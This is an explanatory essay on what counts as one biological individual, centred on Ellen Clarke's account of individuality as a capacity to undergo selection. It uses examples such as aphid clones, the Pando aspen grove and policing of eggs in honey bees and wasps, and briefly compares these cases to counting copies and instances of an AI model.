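# Individuality as the capacity to undergo selection, in organisms and in groups of AI agents

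## Why is it hard to say what counts as one biological individual?

A biological individual is a single living thing, the unit a biologist counts as one in a population. Most animals are easy to count. Dupré (2026), in *Ellen Clarke's The Units of Life*, a review of a recent book on the subject, gives the example of an elephant, which an observer will probably count as exactly one. But biologists also study corals, lichens, strawberry runners and bee colonies, where it is hard to distinguish a part, a whole and a group. Attempts to do so go back to the late eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* reports that two historians, Scott Lidgard and Lynne Nyhart, reviewed two hundred years of this literature and found 23 criteria for individuality.

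Aphids are a standard example of the difficulty. These small sap-sucking insects breed without sex all summer, each female producing daughters from unfertilised eggs, and mate only once, at the end of the season. All the insects descended this way from one fertilised egg form a clone. Loxdale (2008), in *Was Dan Janzen (1977) right about aphid clones being a ‘super-organism’*, cites an estimate that a single female could, in perfect weather and without predators, leave 7.6 × 10²⁸ offspring in one season. In 1977 the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that the whole clone is one individual made up of many small pieces, so all the aphids infesting a field might count as a single individual.

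Pando, in Utah's Fishlake National Forest, looks like a wood of aspen trees. The U.S. Forest Service counts more than 40,000 trees on 106 acres, but they are shoots of one clone with a common root system, so the agency describes Pando as probably the largest organism ever found, at nearly 13 million pounds. Botanists call each trunk a ramet and the whole clone a genet. These terms make it clearer what is being counted, but they don't settle which count an evolutionary biologist should use.

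The same question comes up outside biology. Suppose a company trains one AI model and runs ten thousand copies of it at once, each working for a different customer. An engineer could fairly count one system, because the copies are identical files, or ten thousand, because each has its own job and can fail at it separately.

In evolutionary biology, fitness is roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves, so biologists cannot measure it without first deciding what counts as one individual. This is the main reason the philosopher Ellen Clarke gives in *The Problem of Biological Individuality* (2010) for thinking that biology needs the concept of an individual.

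### Lewontin's conditions

The usual starting point is a list of what natural selection needs. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: members of a population differ from one another (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability).

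Two strains of bacteria grow in a flask with more food than they can use. One divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and daughter cells divide at the same rate as their mother. If the strains start in equal numbers, the fast one makes up two thirds of the cells after one hour (8 to every 4) and four fifths after two (64 to every 16). Lewontin used this example, though not these division times, to show that selection doesn't require scarce resources. It also shows that fitness can depend on how fast organisms reproduce. Every cell in both strains leaves exactly two daughters, so counting offspring per parent would not reveal the difference between them.

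Lewontin's wording of the heritability condition is too strong. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, but height no longer affects reproduction in the next generation. The population becomes taller even though fitness is not heritable, so it is enough for the trait to be heritable. Below, "heritable variation in fitness" means differences between things that affect how many successors they leave and that those successors inherit. A unit of selection is a thing whose kind shows such variation.

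The conditions in this list are not specific to genes or organisms. Lewontin stressed that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission, and that molecules, cells and whole populations can all be units of selection. Selection can also act at two levels at once, in opposite directions. In the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle in the cell fluid displaces the normal kind as it multiplies, but moulds that carry only the mutant die. The same piece of living matter may therefore contain more than one unit of selection, which is why aphids are a difficult case.

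### What the clone-counter misses

Clarke's *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013) describes an invented case in which every insect in a clone starts the summer with the same variant of a gene, A1. One insect then mutates to A2 and passes it to her daughters. The A2 insects leave more daughters than the rest, and by autumn 80% of the clone carries A2.

A biologist who counts each clone as one individual would record this one as a single individual of type A1. She would measure its success by the number of new clones it founds, and expect most of those to be A1, since offspring resemble their parents. Because she assumes that a clone contains no variation to select among, her data would miss the summer's selection. If the insects that mated in autumn were a fair sample of the clone, eight in ten of them carried A2, and in spring she would find that the new clones differed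 from the old one for no reason she could see. If A1 clones had been founding more new clones than their rivals, she would also predict that A1 would spread, even while selection inside each clone was getting rid of it.

A biologist who counts insects sees an ordinary case of natural selection. The insects vary, A2 carriers leave more daughters, and the daughters inherit A2. She can track A2's share through the summer and roughly predict its share in spring. That doesn't make the insect the right unit in every case. If clones also flourished or died out as wholes, counting only insects could miss that. She needs to know whether selection can act within clones, between them, or both.

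Clarke's percentages imply strong selection. If A2 starts at one insect in a thousand and the summer allows 14 generations, its carriers need about 1.8 times as many daughters per generation as their rivals to reach 80%. A new insecticide might create a difference that large, but a slightly better way of digesting sap probably would not. But the argument depends on whether heritable differences arise inside clones at all, not on the size of the shift, and Janzen's view holds only if those differences are negligible.

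Loxdale thinks the members of an aphid clone are far from genetically identical. The spotted alfalfa aphid reached the United States in the early 1950s, probably as one or a very few asexual founders. One large Californian valley then produced about 1.7 × 10¹¹ of them over two growing seasons. At a conservative rate of one mutation per gene in every ten million births, that makes about 17,000 mutations in any given gene, and resistance to organophosphorus insecticides did develop very quickly. The DNA evidence is more mixed. In a laboratory study of grape phylloxera, a relative of the aphids, 123 of 156 insects from eight asexual lineages showed at least one mutation within 15 generations. But the mutations were scattered at random instead of building up along particular lineages, and most of the mutations researchers have found in aphid clones are in body cells, so offspring don't inherit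 them. The insecticide resistance is better evidence of heritable variation, since a strain can only become resistant if mothers pass the resistance on.

The matching evidence for Pando is weaker still. *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando*, a preprint based on DNA samples from across the grove, estimates that the clone is tens of thousands of years old and reports mutations present in only some stems. The researchers concede that either they missed roughly 80% of the real mutations or only 20% of those they found are real. Two reviewers doubted that the data could support the results. Stems close together shared hardly more mutations than stems far apart, which one reviewer took as a sign of false positives. It remains unclear whether Pando's stems differ in ways that selection could act on.

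### Six rival definitions

Janzen's view is one of a family of definitions based on sexual reproduction, in which an individual is everything that grows by cell division from one fertilised egg. Five other proposals have had serious defenders.

- On the bottleneck view, an individual is everything that grows from a stage of one or a few cells, fertilised or not.
- On the germ-line view, an individual has some parts that specialise in founding the next generation, while the rest only keep the whole alive.
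- On the genetic view, all the parts of an individual share one genotype, and some writers add that no other individual may have it.
- On the boundary view, an individual has an edge, such as a skin or a cell wall, and no gaps inside.
- On the immune view, an individual extends as far as its immune system accepts tissue as its own.

For a mouse these amount to the same thing. In other cases they differ, as Clarke showed by applying a set of tests to six cases. One is the Portuguese man o'war, a stinging sea creature that looks like a single jellyfish but that most zoologists describe as a colony of smaller animals. A question mark means Clarke could not decide the case.

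| Definition | Lobster's claw | Aspen grove | Puppy | Bee colony | Man o'war | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual origin | no | ? | yes | no | ? | no |
| Bottleneck | no | ? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Germ line | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Boundary | yes | ? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Immune response | no | ? | yes | ? | yes | yes |

These verdicts are rough, and Clarke invites readers to dispute them. The bee colony passes the bottleneck test only if a founding group that is small relative to the full-grown colony counts as a bottleneck. She left out the genetic view because nobody can judge genetic uniformity without measuring it. No two rows match, and there is no easy way to combine them. Only the puppy counts as an individual if every feature is required, but even the lobster's claw counts if any single feature is enough.

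Biologists could agree on every fact about a fungus in Michigan and still disagree about whether it is one individual. In 1992 a team announced that the fungus, which covered 15 hectares and was about 1,500 years old, was one of the largest individuals on Earth. Their evidence was that samples from across the site matched genetically. Clive Brasier replied that the fungus had no clear boundary and had broken up into separately functioning pieces, so it was better described as a population.

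Some of the definitions also fail by their own standards. Godfrey-Smith, in the textbook chapter *Individuals*, objects that on Janzen's view bacteria do not reproduce when they divide, unless there is a significant mutation. The two strains in the flask would then be two individuals growing at different speeds, with no selection between them. A definition that requires strict genetic uniformity also fails. A human body begins as one cell, but mutations accumulate at every division, so its cells are only approximately identical genetically.

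Part of the disagreement comes from different interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evolutionary individuals, which take part in natural selection, from physiological individuals, which are working wholes with a metabolism. A surgeon has good reason to care about the immune boundary, for example, because it affects whether a graft will take. Each science can sensibly count in its own way for many purposes, but this doesn't help two evolutionary biologists whose counts lead them to different forecasts about the same aphids. Clarke's answer is that an individual needs two kinds of mechanisms. One kind limits selection among its parts, as bottlenecks and germ lines do. The other increases or maintains its capacity to undergo selection in competition with others of its kind, as sex does by making offspring differ.

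### New individuals from old ones

Any definition also has to allow for the fact that individuals themselves evolved. The first animals came from cells that had previously lived on their own. Biologists use the term "evolutionary transition in individuality" for an event in which formerly independent individuals become parts of a new one. The eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up plants and animals, began perhaps 1.5 billion years ago when one cell swallowed another. The descendants of the swallowed cell include the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and keep only remnants of a capacity to reproduce independently. Multicellular organisms arose several times, probably in each case when a cell divided and its daughters stayed attached. Godfrey-Smith describes the parts as losing some of their own capacity to evolve as the whole gains one. Human cells still vary, divide and pass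 on their traits, but an advantage that one cell gains over its neighbours has little lasting effect unless the cell is in the line that produces eggs or sperm. A transition can also stop partway, leaving intermediate cases that no sharp definition fits well.

### Copies of an AI model

A present-day AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Weights are data, so anyone who has them can copy them exactly. An AI instance is one running copy of a model. An AI agent is an instance that works towards a goal over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. An AI team is several agents that work on shared tasks and have instructions, memory or a coordinator in common.

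Instances of one model can behave quite differently. An operator typically gives each instance a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier work that the surrounding software feeds back to the model. Neither changes the model's weights, but fine-tuning, a further round of training that often uses a narrower set of examples, does change them and produces a new variant of the model.

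Someone who counts AI systems by their weights is in much the same position as the biologist who counts clones. Suppose one instance saves a note that makes it better at its job, and the operator therefore copies its memory into more of the next day's instances. The note then spreads through the instances much as A2 spread through the clone, although the weights stay identical. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so copied text can in principle serve the same function as copied DNA. If the operator instead wipes every memory at midnight and starts each morning from the same prompt, the instances still differ during the day, but their successors don't inherit those differences.

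## What does it mean to define an individual by its capacity to undergo selection?

Each rival definition picks out a different structure or process. In *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, Clarke asks how these structures and processes affect natural selection. She defines individuals by those effects and treats the structures and processes as different ways of producing them.

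### Two kinds of mechanism

Clarke defines a policing mechanism as any mechanism that inhibits an object's capacity to undergo selection among its own parts. This includes growth from a single cell as well as punishment and surveillance. When all the cells of an adult body descend from one cell, they differ very little, so selection has little to act on. Policing matters because selection among cells can favour free riders, which benefit from other cells' work while putting their own resources into multiplying.

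Several biologists had already defined the individual by the absence of conflict among its parts. Clarke objects that a human muscle cell would pass their test, because its genes and other components hardly compete with one another. Yet nobody studying human evolution would count muscle cells as individuals, because the body prevents them from evolving as separate lineages. An individual must therefore also be able to undergo selection itself.

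A demarcation mechanism is any mechanism that increases or maintains an object's capacity to undergo selection against other objects. Clarke's main example is sex. Janzen thought sexual reproduction was essential because it combines genes in new ways, whereas cloning only copies them. Clarke agrees that sex matters because it creates heritable differences between offspring, but she doesn't require it because other processes can create them too.

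Individuating mechanisms include both demarcation and policing mechanisms, and Clarke claims that biological individuals are all and only those objects that have both kinds. The muscle cell is not an individual because it lacks demarcation, and neither is an aphid clone if nothing limits selection among its insects. The two functions also conflict across levels, since anything that helps cells compete as separate units weakens the policing of the body they belong to.

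These mechanisms can act on any of Lewontin's conditions, by changing how much the members of a collection differ, how much the differences affect their fitness, or how far their successors inherit them. The differences need not be genetic. Clarke argues that even a biologist with magical glasses that reveal every gene could not pick out the individuals by looking for genetic uniformity. Cells with different genes may have no way to pass on their differences. Selection can act among genetically identical aphids, though, if they carry different strains of *Buchnera*, bacteria that affect how many young an aphid has and that mothers transmit to their daughters.

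### One function, many structures

Philosophers call a function multiply realizable when quite different structures can perform it. Clarke thinks individuality is multiply realizable, as eyes are. Insects, molluscs and owls all have eyes, although the structures differ greatly, and a biologist who defined an eye by the anatomy of an owl's would have to deny that a fly has any. Similarly, a creature could lack every mechanism that suppresses selection among the cells of a vertebrate and still be an individual, provided that other mechanisms suppressed selection among its parts.

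Clarke uses this to reconcile competing definitions of the individual. She counts at least fifteen in the literature, and thinks most of them correctly identify a mechanism and its importance, but wrongly require every individual to have it. For example, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Leo Buss argued over whether bottlenecks or germ lines matter more when a group of cells becomes an individual. If both work by reducing selection among cells, we don't need to choose between them to define the individual.

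Clarke admits that the strength of this argument depends on how appealing a unified account is and how credible the views it unifies are. The argument is also more persuasive for some rivals than for others. Defenders of bottlenecks were already worried about competition among cells, so they give up little by accepting her version. Someone who values the immune boundary because it explains how a body keeps itself working gains little from learning that it also affects selection. Janzen may have to give up his conclusion about aphids, even though Clarke keeps his reason for caring about sex.

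### Counting that supports predictions

Clarke also argues, without relying on earlier writers' views, that a biologist who wants reliable forecasts should look for individuating mechanisms and count individuals at the levels they favour. This is because the mechanisms, by definition, determine how much heritable variation in fitness the things at each level show. With aphids, the biologist would ask what, if anything, prevents a useful mutation from spreading inside a clone.

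In *Is evolution fundamental when it comes to defining biological ontology?*, Clarke (2020) applies this reasoning to plants of the genus *Medicago* and the soil bacteria that live in their roots. The bacteria supply nitrogen and receive carbon in return, and one plant may house ten or more strains. The philosopher Maureen O'Malley treats the plant and its bacteria as one metabolic individual. Clarke counts the plant as one individual and each bacterium as another. The seeds travel above ground while the bacteria spread through the soil, so a seedling usually picks up different strains from those its parent had. If one plant and one strain did unusually well together, the plant's offspring would rarely inherit the partnership, so a forecast that treated the pair as a unit would be wrong. The partners also have conflicting interests. A plant can give less carbon and oxygen to root nodules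 that produce too little nitrogen, which helps explain why cheating bacteria haven't ruined the arrangement.

This is the better of the two arguments, because evidence can count against a choice of unit. If forecasts based on whole clones kept succeeding, Clarke would have reason to count clones as individuals. But the argument supports her concept only for evolutionary purposes, and she accepts that other concepts refer to real things too. It also depends on the assumption that anything able to undergo selection at its own level is an individual. In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto disputes that a unit of selection must be an individual.

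### Why a capacity?

If every rabbit in a field happened to leave exactly three young one year, no selection would act among the rabbits that year, but it would be odd to say they had temporarily stopped being individuals. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, uses this kind of case to argue against defining individuals by the selection they actually undergo. Under that definition, their status would depend on luck, the environment and population size, and could change with every generation.

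Another option is to define individuals by their history. Some biologists identify individuals by adaptations such as an animal's complex organs, which are good evidence that selection acted on its ancestors. This works for explaining the past, but a biologist who wants to predict what will happen next needs to know whether that kind of thing can still undergo selection, because it may have lost the capacity.

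Clarke therefore chooses the capacity for selection. Nobody can directly observe a capacity that isn't in use, so the mechanisms are important evidence of it. If an animal has a germ line, a biologist can infer that its other cells won't found lineages of their own, without waiting to see whether any do.

A mule grows from a single cell, has a germ line and a complex immune system, and seeks out mates, but it almost never has offspring. The mechanisms that make a horse an individual don't give a mule the capacity to take part in evolution. Clarke's 2016 definition therefore requires both the mechanisms and the capacity. It defines an evolutionary individual as a collection of living parts that has some capacity to respond to selection between it and other such collections, and that has this capacity because of its individuating mechanisms. By this standard a mule is not an evolutionary individual,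 although it is an individual in the everyday sense.

### Individuality in degrees

Mechanisms can do their work well or badly, so Clarke concludes that individuality comes in degrees, and she proposes a way to estimate them. Let B be the amount of selection between groups and W the amount within them, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. The group's degree of individuality is then roughly

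B ÷ (B + W)

which runs from 0, when all selection acts within groups, to 1, when all of it acts between them.

Suppose there are two groups of ten cells. Some cells, the producers, release an enzyme that helps every cell in their group digest food. Making the enzyme leaves each producer with one fewer offspring. All the cells reproduce by cloning themselves and then die.

| | Producers at the start | Offspring per producer | Offspring per non-producer | Producers in the next generation |
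|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 | 6 | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Group 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 | 3 | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| Both together | 10 of 20 (50%) | – | – | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Producers become rarer in each group but more common overall, because the group with more producers grows faster. The Price equation, a formula from the geneticist George Price, separates these effects using covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. Across the groups, the covariance between average offspring number (5.2 and 2.8) and the share of producers (0.8 and 0.2) is 0.36. Within each group, the covariance between a cell's offspring number and its being a producer is −0.16. So B is 0.36, W is 0.16, and about 69% of the selection acts between groups.

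If a policing mechanism made all the cells in a group leave the same number of offspring, W would fall to zero and the groups would score 1. If the cells mixed so thoroughly that each group started with five producers, B would fall to zero and the groups would score 0.

Some biologists reject the Price equation as a measure of selection at different levels, and Clarke invites them to substitute another measure. Whichever is used, she treats the result as a proxy for a group's capacity to undergo selection. One generation's figures are an imperfect guide to that capacity, just as an animal's number of offspring is an imperfect guide to its fitness, since a healthy animal may have few young through bad luck. Repeated measurements on groups of the same type give a better estimate.

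The formula can also give a perfect score of 1 to groups that exist only on paper. Suppose tall giraffes reach more leaves and have more young than short ones, and a biologist sorts the records of a mixed population into a tall group and a short group. Height doesn't vary within either group, so all the selection for height appears to act between them. Clarke accepts such a score as selection between groups only when individuating mechanisms maintain the pattern. If a hormone made giraffes stay together, so that tall animals could not escape the effects of living with short ones, the groups might really undergo selection.

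This is a good reason to keep mechanisms in the definition, but it makes the definition harder to apply. Clarke says that biologists must look to cases of actual selection to justify calling something an individuating mechanism. They can rely on what they know about germ lines or immune systems in a familiar animal, but in an unfamiliar system they would need evidence about both the mechanism and its effect on selection, since a resemblance to a known mechanism could mislead them, as it does with the mule.

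Biologists can still count individuals when individuality comes in degrees. Clarke advises them to count at every level where the capacity for selection is more than negligible, which often means using a model with several levels. The weaker the capacity at a level, the smaller the error from leaving it out. In vertebrates, biologists can usually ignore selection among cells. Clarke prefers a continuous scale, on which one thing can be an individual to some degree and also part of another. Some other theorists recognise an individual only when more than half of the selection, or nearly all of it, acts at its level. In her 2020 chapter, Clarke calls individuals "exclusive" if they have the capacity only at their own level.

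### How the first mechanisms could arise

Clarke also uses degrees to answer an objection about origins. A germ line is a complicated feature that benefits the whole animal, and biologists normally explain such features by natural selection among animals. But if selection cannot act among animals until they have germ lines, the germ line would have to exist before the process that is supposed to have produced it. The same problem arises for every complex individuating mechanism.

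Clarke's reply in the 2013 paper begins with cells that mix freely and compete with one another. A mutation makes one cell and its descendants slightly sticky, perhaps by producing an adhesive molecule, so they sometimes form clumps. Cells in a clump share part of their fate. This slightly reduces the fitness differences among them and creates some between clumps, so a little of the selection shifts from cells to clumps. Stickiness is therefore a simple individuating mechanism, and it arose by mutation alone, without earlier selection among clumps.

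If living in clumps is an advantage, selection among clumps can then favour a mutation that makes them hold together better. Stronger clumps undergo more selection as wholes, so selection can favour still more elaborate mechanisms. After many rounds, the clumps could have something as complex as a germ line. Selection among clumps would have begun without a germ line and later produced one, whereas the stickiness it needed from the start would have arisen before it.

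This removes the logical circle, but it doesn't show that the process will usually finish. For that, clumping has to be advantageous, and new clumps have to resemble the ones they came from. If clumps broke up every day and formed again from randomly mixed cells, a successful clump would pass on little for selection to act on. The process can also reverse. Clarke's 2016 paper notes that several lineages of fungi probably became multicellular and later became single-celled again.

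### One thing, but is it alive?

Policing applies only to something whose parts could themselves undergo selection. A body has cells, and a cell has mitochondria, but eventually there must be something whose parts are not individuals. Godfrey-Smith calls this a simple, as opposed to a collective, and treats bacteria as the standard case, though others would choose viruses or genes. A simple has nothing inside it to police, so it can't satisfy a definition that requires both kinds of mechanism.

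Clarke considers two ways of dealing with this. One is to restrict the definition to collections of living parts, as the 2016 version does. Nothing made of non-living parts can then qualify, however little its parts compete. The other is to broaden the idea of demarcation to cover whatever gives an object the capacity to take part in selection at all. A full account would then have to explain how matter first came to multiply and produce copies that resembled it, which Clarke says would come close to explaining the origin of life. She leaves that question open. Her mechanisms explain much less about what makes something alive than about what makes a living thing a single thing. Similarly, her 2020 chapter counts viruses as evolutionary individuals only if we decide that they are alive.

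The whole biosphere is unlikely to count as an individual, even under the broader definition. Clarke allows that it might if policing were enough, but the definition also requires demarcation, and the biosphere doesn't belong to a population of biospheres that multiply and compete.

### *The Units of Life*

Clarke (2025) develops the account in *The Units of Life*. Dupré reports that the book's central idea is "evolutionary potential", the capacity to found a new evolving lineage. This gives a fairly clear answer about whether an animal's microbes are part of the same individual. An elephant depends on the bacteria in its gut, but its calves generally acquire theirs from the environment, so the elephant and its gut bacteria don't form a single evolutionary individual. Its mitochondria belong to it because they pass to the next generation with the rest of the cell. Microbes that mothers regularly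 pass on at birth or in their milk may belong to it as well.

The book also describes a "Goldilocks" individual, which has perfect policing and perfect demarcation. Animals that reproduce sexually sometimes come close, but most living things fall short in one way or the other. Clarke therefore presents the division of life into separate individuals as an idealization, a useful simplification like an astronomer's treatment of a planet as a point. In her short essay *Kind concepts as idealised models*, she writes that living things exist but are far messier than our categories. According to New Books Network's summary, *Ellen Clarke, "The Units of Life"*, the book argues that scientists can choose boundaries in this way without making individuals merely conventional.

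Pando shows how much choice this leaves. The first few trees clearly belonged to one individual. As roots decayed and mutations accumulated, some groups of trees would have gained evolutionary potential of their own, but no particular moment marks the change from one individual to several. Clarke writes that we decide when Pando stops being a single evolutionary individual, in the sense that "we choose how much error to tolerate".

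Dupré objects because Clarke also calls the evolutionary individual a substance kind, meaning a kind whose members are distinct objects that begin and cease to exist. He argues that one purpose of such kinds is to let us count their members, and that a count achieves little if we choose how to make it. He prefers to treat organisms as processes, which can merge, divide and have vague edges. We can't give an exact number of a river's tributaries, for example, until we decide how large an inflow must be to count as one.

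Clarke briefly answers this line of criticism in the book. She says that the language of substances she uses "is optional", and that the choice between substances and processes makes little difference to her project. Dupré grants that this is true in a way, but he thinks much of her account would look more natural if she adopted his view.

For biologists, Clarke's answer is mostly adequate. Two researchers who tolerate different amounts of error may count different numbers of individuals in Pando, but neither can reduce the error by choosing a different word, and both will count one elephant. Still, Dupré is right that it is strange to make the end of Pando's existence depend on how much error a researcher will accept. Giving up the language of substances would avoid this problem, but it would also weaken Clarke's case against O'Malley. In the 2020 chapter, Clarke presents her concept as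 a way to count individuals and criticizes O'Malley's for leaving it unclear where a metabolic individual begins and ends. If the boundaries of evolutionary individuals are also partly up to us, she can no longer object to O'Malley's concept just because its boundaries are vague. She would have to argue that her boundaries are more useful, because choosing them badly leads to measurable errors in predicting evolution.

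## What stops selection among the parts of an individual?

Each policing mechanism weakens at least one of Lewontin's conditions among the parts of an individual. Some keep the parts alike, some stop differences from affecting how well the parts reproduce, and some stop successors from inheriting those differences. A few do more than one of these.

### Keeping the parts alike

Because an animal's body grows from a single cell, its cells are nearly identical genetically. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) explains why this helps them cooperate. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the animal's eggs or sperm carry the same genes. A gene that makes skin cells work for the body can therefore spread if the body reproduces more as a result.

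Mutations can make an animal's cells differ genetically, but starting each generation from a single cell limits the damage. If a mutation makes a cell multiply faster and do less work, and some of that cell's descendants become eggs, every cell in an animal that grows from one of those eggs will carry the mutation. The mutants then have no normal cells to exploit, so the animal will probably do badly against its rivals. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, usually reproduces by growing a bud of many cells instead. A bud can contain both mutant and normal cells, so the mutants could keep gaining at the normal cells' expense for many generations.

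Slime moulds illustrate what can happen without a bottleneck. When *Dictyostelium discoideum* reproduces as a group, separate amoebae gather and build a stalk with spores on top, and the cells in the stalk leave no offspring. The gathered cells have an average relatedness of 0.98. Relatedness is roughly the probability that two individuals share a gene copy by descent, so clones score 1. Even at 0.98, selfish variants can spread by forming more than their share of the spores. Howe and colleagues report that complex bodies with several types of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that form by cell division.

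Some animals can manage without a regular bottleneck, though. Strains of the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* that reproduce only by splitting have been kept in laboratories for decades, and they seem to function as well as their sexual relatives. But they carry more varied mitochondria, which suggests more scope for selection inside them.

Mitochondria have their own genes and multiply inside the cell, so they too could compete. Most animals inherit them only from the mother, so a fertilised egg starts with less variation than if both parents contributed. A variant that multiplies quickly at the cell's expense also stays in the female line it harms, whereas with two contributing parents it could enter a new family at every mating. A male's mitochondria leave no descendants however fast they multiply in his body, so any advantage they gain there is not inherited.

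Programmed cell death removes variation after it has arisen. Cells can destroy themselves, and when a mutation triggers this process, the mutant cell dies before it can found a lineage. This is itself a kind of selection among cells, since some survive and others don't, but it removes variants that might otherwise have spread at the body's expense.

### Differences that bring no advantage

Parts can also differ, and pass on their differences, without gaining an advantage. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, puts one of the two copies into each egg or sperm, and normally both copies have an equal chance of being included. Neither copy can therefore be passed on more often by competing with the other inside the body.

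If meiosis were unfair, a rare gene copy might get into 90% of its carriers' eggs or sperm while cutting the number of their offspring by 20%. For every offspring a healthy animal would have, the copy would pass on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 copies of itself, compared with 0.5 for a normal copy. It would spread even though it harmed every animal that carried it. With fair meiosis, it would pass on only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 copies, and selection among animals would remove it.

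Honey bees also limit selection within the colony, by eating eggs. A worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested the idea that workers prevent one another from producing sons by eating these eggs. They chose honey bees because of the unusual pattern of relatedness within the colony. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to her brother, the queen's son, so she would gain by laying. Her relatedness to a sister's son depends on how many males the queen has mated with. It is 0.375 if the queen has mated with one male, but 0.15 if she has mated with ten, which is well below the 0.25 for a brother. Honey bee queens mate with 10 to 20 males. A worker therefore helps pass on more copies of her genes if she destroys her sisters' eggs and spares the queen's.

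In the experiment, colonies received both worker-laid and queen-laid eggs. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) later tabulated the results from 24 trials in 20 colonies. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs had survived (0.7%), against 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%). More than half of the queen-laid eggs also disappeared, so the raw losses of worker-laid eggs overstate how much the bees discriminated, but a queen-laid egg was still about 67 times as likely to survive.

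Honey bee workers still lay eggs. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, used enzyme markers to identify the mothers of nearly 2,000 eggs from four ordinary colonies. Workers had laid an estimated 7% of the male eggs, though the data are consistent with about 4% to 14%. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. In two of the colonies, about 2.6% of the remaining worker-laid eggs disappeared every minute, so half were gone in under half an hour.

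### Does policing also deter?

If nestmates eat nearly every egg a worker lays, laying wastes effort she could have spent helping the colony. Natural selection should then favour workers that don't lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this prediction in nine wasp species and the honey bee, all with a single queen in each colony. They measured the effectiveness of policing by comparing the survival of worker-laid and queen-laid eggs. Effectiveness is 100% if no worker-laid eggs survive and zero if both kinds survive equally well. They also dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries. Five of the species illustrate the range of results.

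| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Relatedness among workers | Active ovaries, colony with queen | Active ovaries, colony without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 98% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 0.51 | 1% | 30% |
| European hornet | 98% | 0.68 | 3% | 12% |
| Saxon wasp | 88% | 0.62 | 12% | 12% |
| *Polistes chinensis*, a paper wasp | 41% | 0.75 | 32% | 26% |

Across all ten species, stronger policing went with fewer egg-laying workers (a correlation of −0.94), and the pattern held when the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. In colonies with a queen, more workers had active ovaries in the species where workers were more closely related, though close relatives might be expected to sacrifice more for one another. Closer relatedness went with fewer workers with active ovaries only in colonies without a queen, where policing stops.

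Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay if nobody policed them. A laying worker gains sons, but the colony loses her labour. In a large colony where workers produce most of the males, the gain and the loss balance when the proportion of layers reaches

(1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the relatedness among workers. For honey bees, with r at 0.3, this gives 54%. The 36% found in queenless colonies is much closer to that figure than to the 0.07% found in colonies with a queen. Family ties alone therefore can't explain why honey bee workers lay so little.

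Ten species is a small sample, and deterrence isn't equally clear in all of them. In the Saxon wasp, workers were as likely to have active ovaries with a queen as without one. Workers lay about 81% of the male eggs in that species, and even after policing they are the mothers of about 35% of the adult males. So policing that destroys most worker-laid eggs can still leave plenty of room for selection among workers.

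Biologists also disagree about why policing evolved. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller 2004) compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, so relatedness alone would not favour policing. Yet in 30 of those 43, workers produced fewer than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller think an important part of the explanation is that unchecked laying wastes labour and produces surplus brood. Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply with a later analysis of more than 100 species, which found that policing was more common where relatedness favours it, but they concede that much of the variation remains unexplained. Clarke's account doesn't depend on who is right, because egg-eating limits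 selection among workers whichever benefit caused it to evolve.

### Stopping inheritance

After only four rounds of cell division, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* sets aside its germ line, the cells that will produce its eggs and sperm. If those cells are removed, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. Its other cells, the soma, divide and mutate, but their mutations die with the worm. The earlier an animal separates its germ line, the less time there is for a mutant cell that multiplies at the animal's expense to arise and enter it.

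That description treats the germ line as a barrier to inheritance, as the biologist Leo Buss did. Godfrey-Smith instead emphasizes that the germ line breaks the link between variation and fitness. Whether a cell joins the germ line depends on its position in the embryo, so its own traits no longer decide how well it reproduces. Clarke observes that on both accounts there is less selection inside the organism.

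Buss argued in 1987 that conflict between cell lines explains why germ lines exist. Seger (1988), in *Evolution of individuality by Leo W. Buss*, summarises the pattern behind this argument, which is that animals often die of cancer and almost always set aside a germ line, whereas plants seldom do either. A common explanation is that rigid walls hold plant cells in place, so a rogue cell line can do less harm and a plant needs less protection against it.

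John Maynard Smith disagreed with Buss about which cause matters most. He and Eörs Szathmáry argued that the main reason competition between cells doesn't disrupt the body is that development usually starts from a single cell.

Each side has a weak point, and Maynard Smith's is the mutations that arise as the body grows. *Individuals* cites a calculation by Austin Burt and Robert Trivers, who estimate that a human body has about 10¹² cell divisions a day and that each letter of the DNA has about a one in 10⁹ chance of mutating at each division. At those rates, every letter mutates about a thousand times a day somewhere in the body. A bottleneck removes this variation between generations but can't stop it from building up during a lifetime.

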